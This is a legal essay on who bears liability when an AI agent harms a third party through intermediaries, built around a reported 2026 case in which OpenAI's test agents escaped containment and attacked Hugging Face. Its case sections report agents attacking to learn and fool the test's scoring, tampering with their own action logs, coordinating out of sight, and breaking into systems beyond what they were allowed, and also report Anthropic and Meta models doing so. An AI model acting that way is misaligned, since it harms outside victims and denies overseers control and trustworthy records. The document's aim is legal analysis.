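# Allocating liability when an AI agent harms third parties through intermediaries

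## The problem and the law it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, but an agent runs code, logs in to services and moves data itself, often with nobody watching each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares the older language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. Because an agent works over networks, it can pass through computers that belong to firms its owner has never dealt with and do damage beyond them. In its simplest form, the legal problem is who pays when one firm's agent uses a second firm's service to harm a third firm that has a contract with neither.

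A similar case occurred in July 2026. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI development hub Hugging Face, partly through a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. No settled body of law covers such a case, so for now lawyers reason from ordinary accident law. Mark Geistfeld is one of two law professors drafting the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of principles for courts and legislators. At the project's launch in 2024, he said there was too little case law to summarise usefully. Geistfeld named the allocation of responsibility along the supply chain as one of the hard questions. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous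 AI remains legally unsettled.

### The parties and an invented case

The Operator is the firm that runs the agent; some bills call it the deployer. The Developer is the firm that built the model inside the agent, and it may be the same firm as the Operator. The Victim is the firm that suffers the loss. An Intermediary is any firm whose service, account or software the agent passes through on its way to the Victim. The two kinds of Intermediary that matter most here are Hosts and Tenants. A Host rents out computing infrastructure, as cloud companies do. A Tenant is a Host's customer, whose own software runs on the Host's infrastructure. The labels describe a firm's part in one incident, so a cloud company is the Operator in an incident involving an agent it runs itself.

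Suppose that an Operator gives its agent a lawful task. The agent finds a server that a Tenant left without access controls on a Host's cloud, and enters it. From there it attacks a Victim and causes a loss of $10 million. Nobody at the Operator told the agent to break in. The Host and the Tenant have a contract with each other. The Victim has no contract with any of the other firms, and the Operator had never heard of the Tenant.

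### Why an ordinary accident is a poor guide

When a driver runs a red light and hits a parked car, there is one careless act and one obvious defendant. In the invented case, four firms might each have prevented the $10 million loss: the Operator by confining its agent better, the Tenant by closing the server, the Host by noticing the traffic, and the Victim by having stronger defences. If any one of these steps would have stopped the attack, each omission is a cause of the whole loss, so a court cannot divide the loss by causation alone.

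Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, describes a related "many hands" problem, in which so many actors contribute to an agent that a victim may struggle to prove that any one of them caused the harm. The brief is mainly about suppliers, such as the firms that train the model, fine-tune it and build the software around it. Those firms mostly know each other and can agree in advance who bears which risk, which the Operator and the Tenant could not have done.

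The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the group suggested in a draft that chains of contracts will usually govern losses from AI, so cases needing a separate negligence analysis may be rare. This is plausible for a bank and its chatbot vendor, but less convincing for an agent that finds firms to deal with online on its own, because nobody can negotiate contracts with those firms in advance.

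The agent that broke in cannot be sued, because a defendant has to be a legal person, which means a human being or an entity, such as a company, that has this status in law. Software does not have that status, and it has no money. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce's final statement of 7 July 2026 likewise starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on people and companies. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential but non-binding summary of American judge-made law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

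A bill in the Ohio Legislature would write into statute the rule that AI systems are not "persons". It would also declare them nonsentient. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises that declaration for treating an unsettled scientific question as certain. Liability does not depend on the answer, since courts routinely order companies to pay even though companies have no inner experience.

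One or more of the Operator, the Developer, the Tenant and the Host therefore pays the $10 million, or the loss stays with the Victim, as it does by default when no claim succeeds.

### Negligence

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets an injured party seek compensation from someone with whom it has no contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. Its broadest claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Legal experts discussing the summer's breaches in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits against AI companies to depend on negligence.

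Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found a four-element account of negligence in nearly every state. Course materials such as Newly Possible's *Torts notes* list five elements because they split causation into factual cause and scope of liability. The five-element list suits cases involving AI agents better, since factual cause and scope of liability raise separate difficulties when a loss passes through several firms. The Victim must establish all five elements against each firm it sues.

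The first question is whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty to avoid harming other people or their property, which a company owes to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The most recent Restatement of tort law on physical harm contains a presumption that this duty exists. Courts depart from the presumption only in exceptional cases, where they can state a principle or policy against it (*For The Defense*, 2010).

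Not all states accept the Restatement's approach to duty. Duty is a question for the judge, as Smith (2023) notes, and its details vary by state. Iowa's courts adopted the Restatement's approach in late 2009, shortly before its formal publication. Arizona's supreme court rejected it in a case about asbestos fibres that workers had carried home on their clothes, and held that the employer owed the public no duty for that exposure. A plaintiff who is a stranger to the defendant can therefore lose in one state before a jury hears anything about carelessness, but get past the duty question in another.

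Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below reasonable care. Foreseeability is important to breach under the newer Restatement, whose drafters removed it from the question of duty, as Steenson (2023) explains. Courts also consider industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, but those practices are still forming for AI agents. Breach concerns the firm's conduct, not the agent's, so a shocking break-in does not by itself prove that the firm breached its duty. A firm can also be careless for months without causing any harm.

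To test factual cause, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes the test as replacing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the claimant still suffers the harm. Suppose the Tenant failed to put a password on its server, as reasonable care required, but the agent would have guessed the password within a minute. The Tenant's carelessness was then not a factual cause of the harm. In limited circumstances, some courts instead accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

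Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause, limits liability for harms that pass the but-for test. Under section 29 of the Restatement, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In the standard illustration, an adult hands a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it and breaks a toe. The adult's carelessness caused the injury, but the adult is not liable for it because the conduct was careless due to the risk that someone would be shot. For a Tenant, the corresponding argument is over whether an open server is careless only because it puts the Tenant's own data at risk, or also because it creates a risk of attacks on outsiders.

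Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law compensates. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property, often does not. The American Law Institute's AI project covers only bodily injury and property damage, which it calls physical harm. Much of a company's loss from a hack may be staff time and lost business, so the Victim cannot assume that the law will compensate its full $10 million loss.

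### Strict, vicarious and product liability

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they caused, however careful they were. American courts apply it to the keeping of wild animals and to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that one could think of AI companies as tiger owners who had put no lock on the cage. A missing lock would support a negligence claim, but under strict liability a tiger's keeper generally has to pay even if the lock was excellent. It is uncertain whether running an AI agent belongs on the list of abnormally dangerous activities. van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing and releasing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they stress how reluctant courts are to add activities. In Axios' *Making companies liable could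 rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. The main case is employment, where an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment (Restatement of Agency, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). A pizza chain pays when its driver injures someone on a delivery, even if it chose and trained the driver well. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so an AI "agent" does not meet this definition. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats AI agents as "fundamentally software" and proposes using agency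 law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, rather than applying it directly. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, expect courts to ask whether the firm that deployed the agent authorised its conduct. The answer is arguable in the invented case, where the firm authorised the task but nobody authorised the break-in.

Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that differs from state to state, although people often call it strict. Claims can also pass up a supply chain. For example, a homeowner can sue the shop that sold a faulty appliance, and the shop can then sue the manufacturer. For AI agents, the first question is whether software counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on this,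 and the most common answer appeared to be no unless the software was part of a physical product. Europe is moving the other way, with a directive due to apply from December 2026 that, Axios reports, will make it easier for people to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

### Why a contract does not bind a stranger

A contract's burdens fall only on those who agreed to them, a principle lawyers call privity. Suppose the Host's terms of service cap its liability at one year's fees, which for the Tenant is $50,000. If the Tenant sues the Host over the incident, the Host can rely on the cap. If the Victim sues, the Host cannot rely on it, because the Victim never agreed to the cap and received nothing in return for it. The general duty of care exists without any contract, so two firms cannot limit what either owes a third party by agreeing between themselves.

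The same rule usually prevents the Victim from claiming the contract's benefits. If the Host promised the Tenant that it would monitor for intrusions, the Victim ordinarily cannot sue on that promise unless the two firms meant it to benefit outsiders. The contract can, however, shift the loss between the two firms afterwards. If the Tenant has given the Host an indemnity, a promise to cover the Host's liability, the Victim can still collect from the Host everything the Host owes. The Host can then claim that amount from the Tenant, but how much it recovers depends on how much money the Tenant has.

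### The order of the work

Lawyers analyzing a loss like this first establish what the agent did, by what route, and which firms could have stopped it. They then look for a claim against each of those firms, since a firm isn't liable for carelessness if it owed the Victim no duty. Next they consider causation, including whether a later act by the agent or another firm ends an earlier firm's liability. If several firms are still liable, the court divides the damages among them and may also take the Victim's own carelessness into account. Contracts and insurance come last because they redistribute, among firms and their insurers, the liability that tort law has already assigned.

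Legislators also have to consider how a liability rule affects precautions against future incidents. Firms decide what to spend on containment, passwords and monitoring long before they know which attack will come, based partly on what they expect to pay afterwards. A rule that puts the entire $10 million on the Operator gives the Tenant little reason to secure its server. If the rule spreads the loss across every firm on the route, each firm's share may be too small to justify a precaution that would be well worth its cost to the group.

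## Establishing what happened and who could have prevented it

The July 2026 incident involved almost the same parties as the invented case. OpenAI built the models and ran the agents, so it was both Developer and Operator. Modal was the Host, one of its customers was the Tenant and Hugging Face was the Victim. But the real route was longer, and the firms had to correct their first public accounts of it.

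### The route to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using a published set of exercises called ExploitGym. In a statement first posted on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies that company as JFrog, which makes JFrog an Intermediary too.

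OpenAI later traced the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed what the agents had done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the reviewers counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

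The agents launched that attack partly from the Tenant's server. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. He said a customer had put a server online that let anyone run code without logging in, but "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way". Hugging Face corrected its report on 29 July to make the same point. By Bubna's account, the Tenant was at fault and the Host was not. But Modal has an interest in that conclusion, and his statement does not establish whether Modal could have noticed the open server or the traffic leaving it.

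OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used credentials that were already public to enter four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. The agents used one account to relay and stage the attack on Hugging Face and another to store data, so the holders of those two accounts are possible defendants as well as victims. The agents only read the contents of the other two accounts, and OpenAI found that neither helped the attack.

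How the credentials became public could affect the holders' liability. A firm is easier to defend if a thief posted its password online than if the firm posted it by mistake. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* describes the credentials as "swiped". It is unclear whether the Modal customer was one of the four. Press reports imply that it was, but its server needed no credentials.

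By Hugging Face's count, the agents took 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and spent more than two and a half days inside its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, which support the live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists.

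Most of that is the cost of responding, which may count as pure economic loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, the computing power was meant to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, so the figure does not indicate how much the company lost.

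Hugging Face's own precautions will also be examined. The agents entered through weaknesses in how it processed datasets, and they spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that it is still unsettled whether the agents found something new in Hugging Face's systems or used a feature the industry already knew could run code. A defendant would prefer the second answer because it makes the Victim look less careful.

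### Identifying OpenAI as the source

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had logged more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent was behind them, but not whose. Cameron notes that Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but that suspicion would not have supported a lawsuit. The company also had to deal with the police and consider what it owed to customers and insurers without knowing whether the attacker was a criminal, a government or a laboratory running a test.

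OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer wondering whether its own data was safe. According to Forlini's August article, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert followed on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement. That was eight days after the attack ended and twelve days after it began, by Hugging Face's dating.

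In *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib instead recalls that Hugging Face approached OpenAI and said OpenAI's agents were responsible. The dated account fits better with Hugging Face's admission on 16 July that it did not know which model was involved. Messages between the two firms would show which account is right. A court would want to know, because a company that discovers its own agents' attack has at least some working monitoring, while one that hears about it from the victim may have none.

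The delay after 13 July probably did not make the break-in at Hugging Face much worse, since the agents had already stopped, but it left OpenAI exposed. Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

### The warnings OpenAI had

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand, and the company had at least two warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. According to Salib, an employee shut the board down but did not raise the alarm. He mentions speculation that the employee thought only one agent was involved. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided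 the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later.

OpenAI conceded in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its lawyers would stress the words about hindsight. Seeing agents misuse an internal tool is some way short of expecting them to spend days attacking another company. But the May observation already included agents reaching the internet, and these agents' task was to break into things. The fact that nobody knew about the particular software flaw is therefore a weaker excuse than it first appears. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that the May warning stayed within one team, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

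A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general lists further warning signs. For example, an agent had reportedly left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The attorneys general took these points from press reports, some of which relied on unnamed sources, so a claimant would still need the underlying documents.

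OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and that unresolved issues will automatically pause the work. These changes show that the precautions were possible, but American courts generally do not let a claimant use precautions adopted after the harm to prove negligence. The May and June warnings are more useful because they came before the harm.

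The next defendant will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Cameron notes that OpenAI's July statement predicted that such incidents would become more common, and argues that foreseeability will look materially different in a second case. The same reasoning could apply to any laboratory that has read the statement.

### Anthropic, Meta and the same contractor

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had already broken into three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. The tests used an environment supplied by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what the company calls a misunderstanding between the two firms. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

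In the most serious incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It later recognised that the systems were real but carried on. In another test, a model published a harmful package on a public software registry, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed. In the third case, the model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

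Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That distinction is useful to researchers but offers little defence against a negligence claim, which alleges just such an operational failure. OpenAI can at least point to a software flaw that nobody knew about, but Anthropic and Irregular left a path to the internet open. Anthropic acknowledges that either firm could have caught the problem by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

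Meta's case became public on 5 August. A spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular responded that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, 2026, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*).

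The two laboratories described the contractor's part differently. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, while Meta named Irregular as the cause. Neither description is neutral or binds a court. A letter about the Meta incident published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

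Meta's first statement lacked the detail to show what checks Meta itself had made. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called it brief and vague, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow. A claimant would particularly want to know the date of the test, since Irregular knew about the problem by 27 July.

The Operator and the Developer can also be separate organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so Anthropic was the Developer and the institute was the Operator.

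### The records that prove the chain

To win a case like Hugging Face's, a claimant must prove every link from the Operator to the loss, and no single firm holds all the records. Hugging Face's logs show what the agents did inside its systems but were not enough to identify the source. The Tenant's and Modal's connection records, if they still exist, could show who entered the open server and where the traffic went next. The four account services may hold similar records.

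OpenAI has most of the rest: the agents' transcripts, the test settings, the security alerts and any notes the on-call staff made on 27 June. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. That prompt would help show how far the attack departed from the assigned task.

JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from a company that provides mediators and arbitrators, says that only a handful of engineers on each side understand the technical chain, and that the firm best placed to explain it has a strong incentive to present its own decisions favorably. Even honest first accounts can be wrong. OpenAI wrote in July that its agents had been looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found in August that the agents could already produce the solutions, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and fool it.

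The same review found that the agents had put considerable effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. A court should therefore be cautious about relying on any one set of logs, and should give more weight to records from separate firms that agree with one another.

METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July. The May and June warnings fell outside that period, so the public account of what OpenAI knew in advance comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Frazier and colleagues, the reviewers worked unpaid and initially had two days, later extended to six.

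This is why the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Companies routinely delete old logs and messages, and a firm that has not been sued may see no reason to stop. In a letter dated 3 August, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and they listed 11 categories of material to keep, including records of how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, records of earlier incidents and anything relating to the unreleased model. They also warned of sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or losing evidence. A court can fine a party for spoliation, or let jurors assume that records the party destroyed on purpose would have hurt its case.

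The request covers only OpenAI's records. The Tenant may be a small company that deletes its logs after a few weeks, so a claimant would need to send a similar letter to each Intermediary as soon as the claimant learns its name.

Some victims will not know they have a claim. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. Salib points out that AI companies have no general duty to disclose such incidents.

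### Legal action so far

Alabama went further than the joint letter on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which compels a company to hand over documents, in an investigation under the state's consumer-protection laws.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, not Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group alleges violations of California's unfair-competition and computer-access laws, on the ground that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access again. The complaint alleges that OpenAI staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it,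 so the May and June warnings will be important in this case too. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

As of 30 September 2026, the day after the filing, no ruling or settlement was public, nor was any suit by Hugging Face, so no court had begun to divide the loss among the firms below.

| Firm | Precaution within its reach | What it knew beforehand | Its own loss |
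|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Operator and Developer) | Stopping the test after either warning; watching the agents in real time | Agents had reached the internet in May; a security alert on 27 June | A break-in to its own systems; investigation costs; paused model work |
| JFrog (software vendor) | Finding and fixing the flaw earlier | No public sign that it knew of the flaw | None reported |
| Modal's customer (Tenant) | Requiring a login | Not public | Unauthorised use of its server |
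| Modal (Host) | Possibly detecting the open server or the traffic from it | Not public | None to its platform, by its own account |
| Holders of the two accounts used in the attack | Replacing the exposed credentials | Not public | Unauthorised use of their accounts |
| Holders of the two accounts that the agents only read | Replacing the exposed credentials, which would not have protected Hugging Face | Not public | Exposure of whatever the agents read |
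| Hugging Face (Victim) | Closing the weaknesses in its dataset processing; faster weekend alerts | Unsettled whether the weaknesses were already known in the industry | Stolen code, data and credentials; the cost of rebuilding and forensic work |

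## Finding a claim against the firm that ran the agent

Hugging Face's chief executive has said the company will not sue OpenAI for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, so its own claims have not yet been tested. The two existing suits come from other parties and are not designed to pay for Hugging Face's losses. The nonprofit that sued in September wants an injunction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

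To get compensation, a Victim must get a claim to a jury, and the Operator has two main chances to end the case before then. It can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint because the law gives no remedy even if every allegation is true. If that fails, then after both sides have exchanged evidence, it can argue that no reasonable jury could find for the Victim on some element of the claim. Computer-misuse claims are most vulnerable on the Operator's state of mind, and negligence claims on the kind of loss the Victim suffered.

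### Computer-misuse statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. The losses it covers include the cost of responding to an intrusion, which suits a Victim whose $10 million loss was largely staff time and forensic work. The difficulty, as Zick (2026) points out in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, is that the Act requires intent and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Law firms cited by the Independent Tribune say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion.

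The closest ruling came on 5 August, when a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' private Amazon accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the decision offers little guidance on agents that access a system without anyone directing them to.

Ryan Calo doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case. He told eNCA that a company "would have to be at least reckless", by which he meant substantially certain that the crime would happen and willing to build or prompt the system anyway. Lawyers usually treat substantial certainty as a form of intent, and use "reckless" for someone who consciously ignores a serious risk. OpenAI's May and June warnings might show recklessness in this ordinary sense, but they don't meet Calo's stricter standard, because an employee who sees agents reach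 the internet is not yet substantially certain that they will break into another company. A civil claim under the CFAA has a lower standard of proof than a prosecution, but the claimant still has to show that the access was intentional.

California's computer-crime statute is more promising, and the nonprofit's suit relies on it. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. The second half fits a firm whose software accessed the system. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant". The statute lets the owner of the computers recover what it reasonably spent on checking whether the intruder had altered anything. Unlike Hugging Face, the nonprofit did not own the computers,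 so it has to explain why it may sue at all.

To stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, the nonprofit cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This probably helps the claim less than the nonprofit hopes, because the claimant still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and pleading ignorance is a different argument from blaming the software. The section also leaves other defences open, including that the company's conduct did not cause the injury.

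The case may therefore depend on how specific OpenAI's knowledge had to be. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents "were running amok", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The May and June warnings give that allegation some support, but no public evidence shows that anyone knew about the access to Hugging Face while it was happening. If general knowledge of escaped agents is enough, the claim should reach a jury. Otherwise, it will probably fail unless internal documents show that OpenAI knew about this particular access.

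### Carelessness in running the test

Zick considers negligence a better fit because it requires no intent. He points to OpenAI's deliberate removal of the safety filters and its inadequate containment. Removing the filters does not by itself prove carelessness, since a test of a model's hacking ability reveals little if the filters stop it from trying. But it does require greater care with everything else, just as a laboratory studying a live virus needs better seals and closer supervision than one studying a harmless strain. OpenAI's decision to continue after the 27 June alert is stronger evidence of carelessness than the removal of the filters.

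The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes a similar argument. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. By Stanciuc's account, the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint also lists earlier incidents involving the RubyGems software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, which a Victim could use to show that OpenAI had reason to expect another.

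The state's suit rests on two theories, neither of which is negligence. One is public nuisance, which lets a government ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the public. A private company can sue on that theory only if it suffered a kind of harm that the general public did not. Hugging Face could plausibly meet that condition, although a nuisance claim over a hacking agent would be new.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply could help OpenAI in a negligence case because common practice is some evidence of reasonable care, though a jury can still find a whole industry careless. It could also hurt OpenAI, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major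 laboratory has identified it.

An Operator with no warnings would be in a much better position. Suppose the agent in the invented case was an ordinary business assistant with its filters on, and nothing similar had happened before. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told eNCA that some people would want courts to ask whether such a break-out was an unavoidable accident, and called the standard of care "a bit unwritten". A Victim suing that Operator would need an expert to identify the missing precaution, and would have few established standards to cite.

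### The rule against recovering pure economic loss

A claim may fail even if the firm that ran the agent was clearly careless. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains the difficulty through two old American cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and a company that had hired the boat sued the dock because it could not use the boat during repairs. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected the claim because the company did not own the propeller and had lost money only through its contract with the boat's owner.

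In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report for a client, and a lender with no connection to the accountants relied on it and lost money. Judge Cardozo, on New York's highest court, refused to make the accountants pay for their negligence. Any number of people may rely on a report, so the accountants could not have known how much they might owe, or to whom.

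The cases illustrate the general rule that nobody owes strangers a duty to avoid causing them purely financial loss. There are exceptions for special relationships, for instance where the defendant invited the claimant to rely on it. The rule also does not cover financial loss that results from damage to the claimant's own property, so the steamboat's owner could claim for the broken propeller and for the income lost during repairs.

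A hacked company will want to be treated like the steamboat's owner. It owns the servers the agent entered, so if a court accepts that the agent damaged them, the company can recover the resulting financial losses. The company's customers are more like the firm that hired the boat. If they lost sales because the service was down, they will usually have no negligence claim against the Operator.

Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical to show how badly the rule fits AI. A famous stock trader's parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the markets. A stranger buys shares because of its remarks and loses money. The trader owes the stranger nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. Under existing doctrine, a developer whose AI agent defrauds strangers likewise owes them nothing, no matter how carelessly it built the agent. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes".

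### What counts as damage to a computer system

Much therefore depends on what counts as property damage. One obstacle is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which Ramakrishnan cites for the point that tort law offers no redress for an intrusion without tangible harm. A former Intel employee had sent mass emails to the company's staff. California's supreme court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails did not damage the machines or stop them from working properly. The time employees spent reading and blocking the messages did not count as harm to the computers. The case was about an intentional tort, but an Operator would use the same reasoning against a negligence claim.

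The Victim's best argument is that the agent corrupted its systems. If an agent deletes files or alters software so that a server no longer works properly, the server is damaged in any ordinary sense. Courts have disagreed about whether data alone is tangible property, so the claim is stronger when the machine itself stops working.

Copied data is a harder case because the owner still has the original. The owner has lost secrecy, which trade-secret and privacy laws protect under their own conditions. Investigation costs alone are harder still, because the company is paying to find out whether its property is damaged and may find that it isn't. Hugging Face's rebuilding work could fall in between, since a careful company replaces a server it can no longer trust even if nobody finds that it was altered.

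Suppose $3 million of the Victim's hypothetical $10 million loss comes from repairing servers that the agent altered and from business lost while they were down. Another $5 million goes to investigation, new credentials and replacing machines the agent may not have touched. The remaining $2 million is the lost commercial value of copied code. In an ordinary negligence claim, probably only the $3 million would reach a jury. Some of the investigation costs might be added if they were part of repairing the altered servers, but the Victim would bear most of the other $7 million.

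### A duty modelled on the intentional torts

Ramakrishnan's main remedy is a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. Intentional torts are deliberate wrongs such as fraud or false imprisonment, and the law often protects people's money and liberty from these wrongs but not from carelessness. Because the new duty would still be a negligence duty, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, even if its agent committed fraud.

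In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, which closely resembles the Hugging Face case, a model repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. If the model counted as an agent capable of breaking the law, its conduct might violate the CFAA. A court that wanted to help the company could borrow the CFAA's prohibition and hold that the developer should have taken care to prevent such conduct. The Victim could then claim its investigation costs without first proving property damage.

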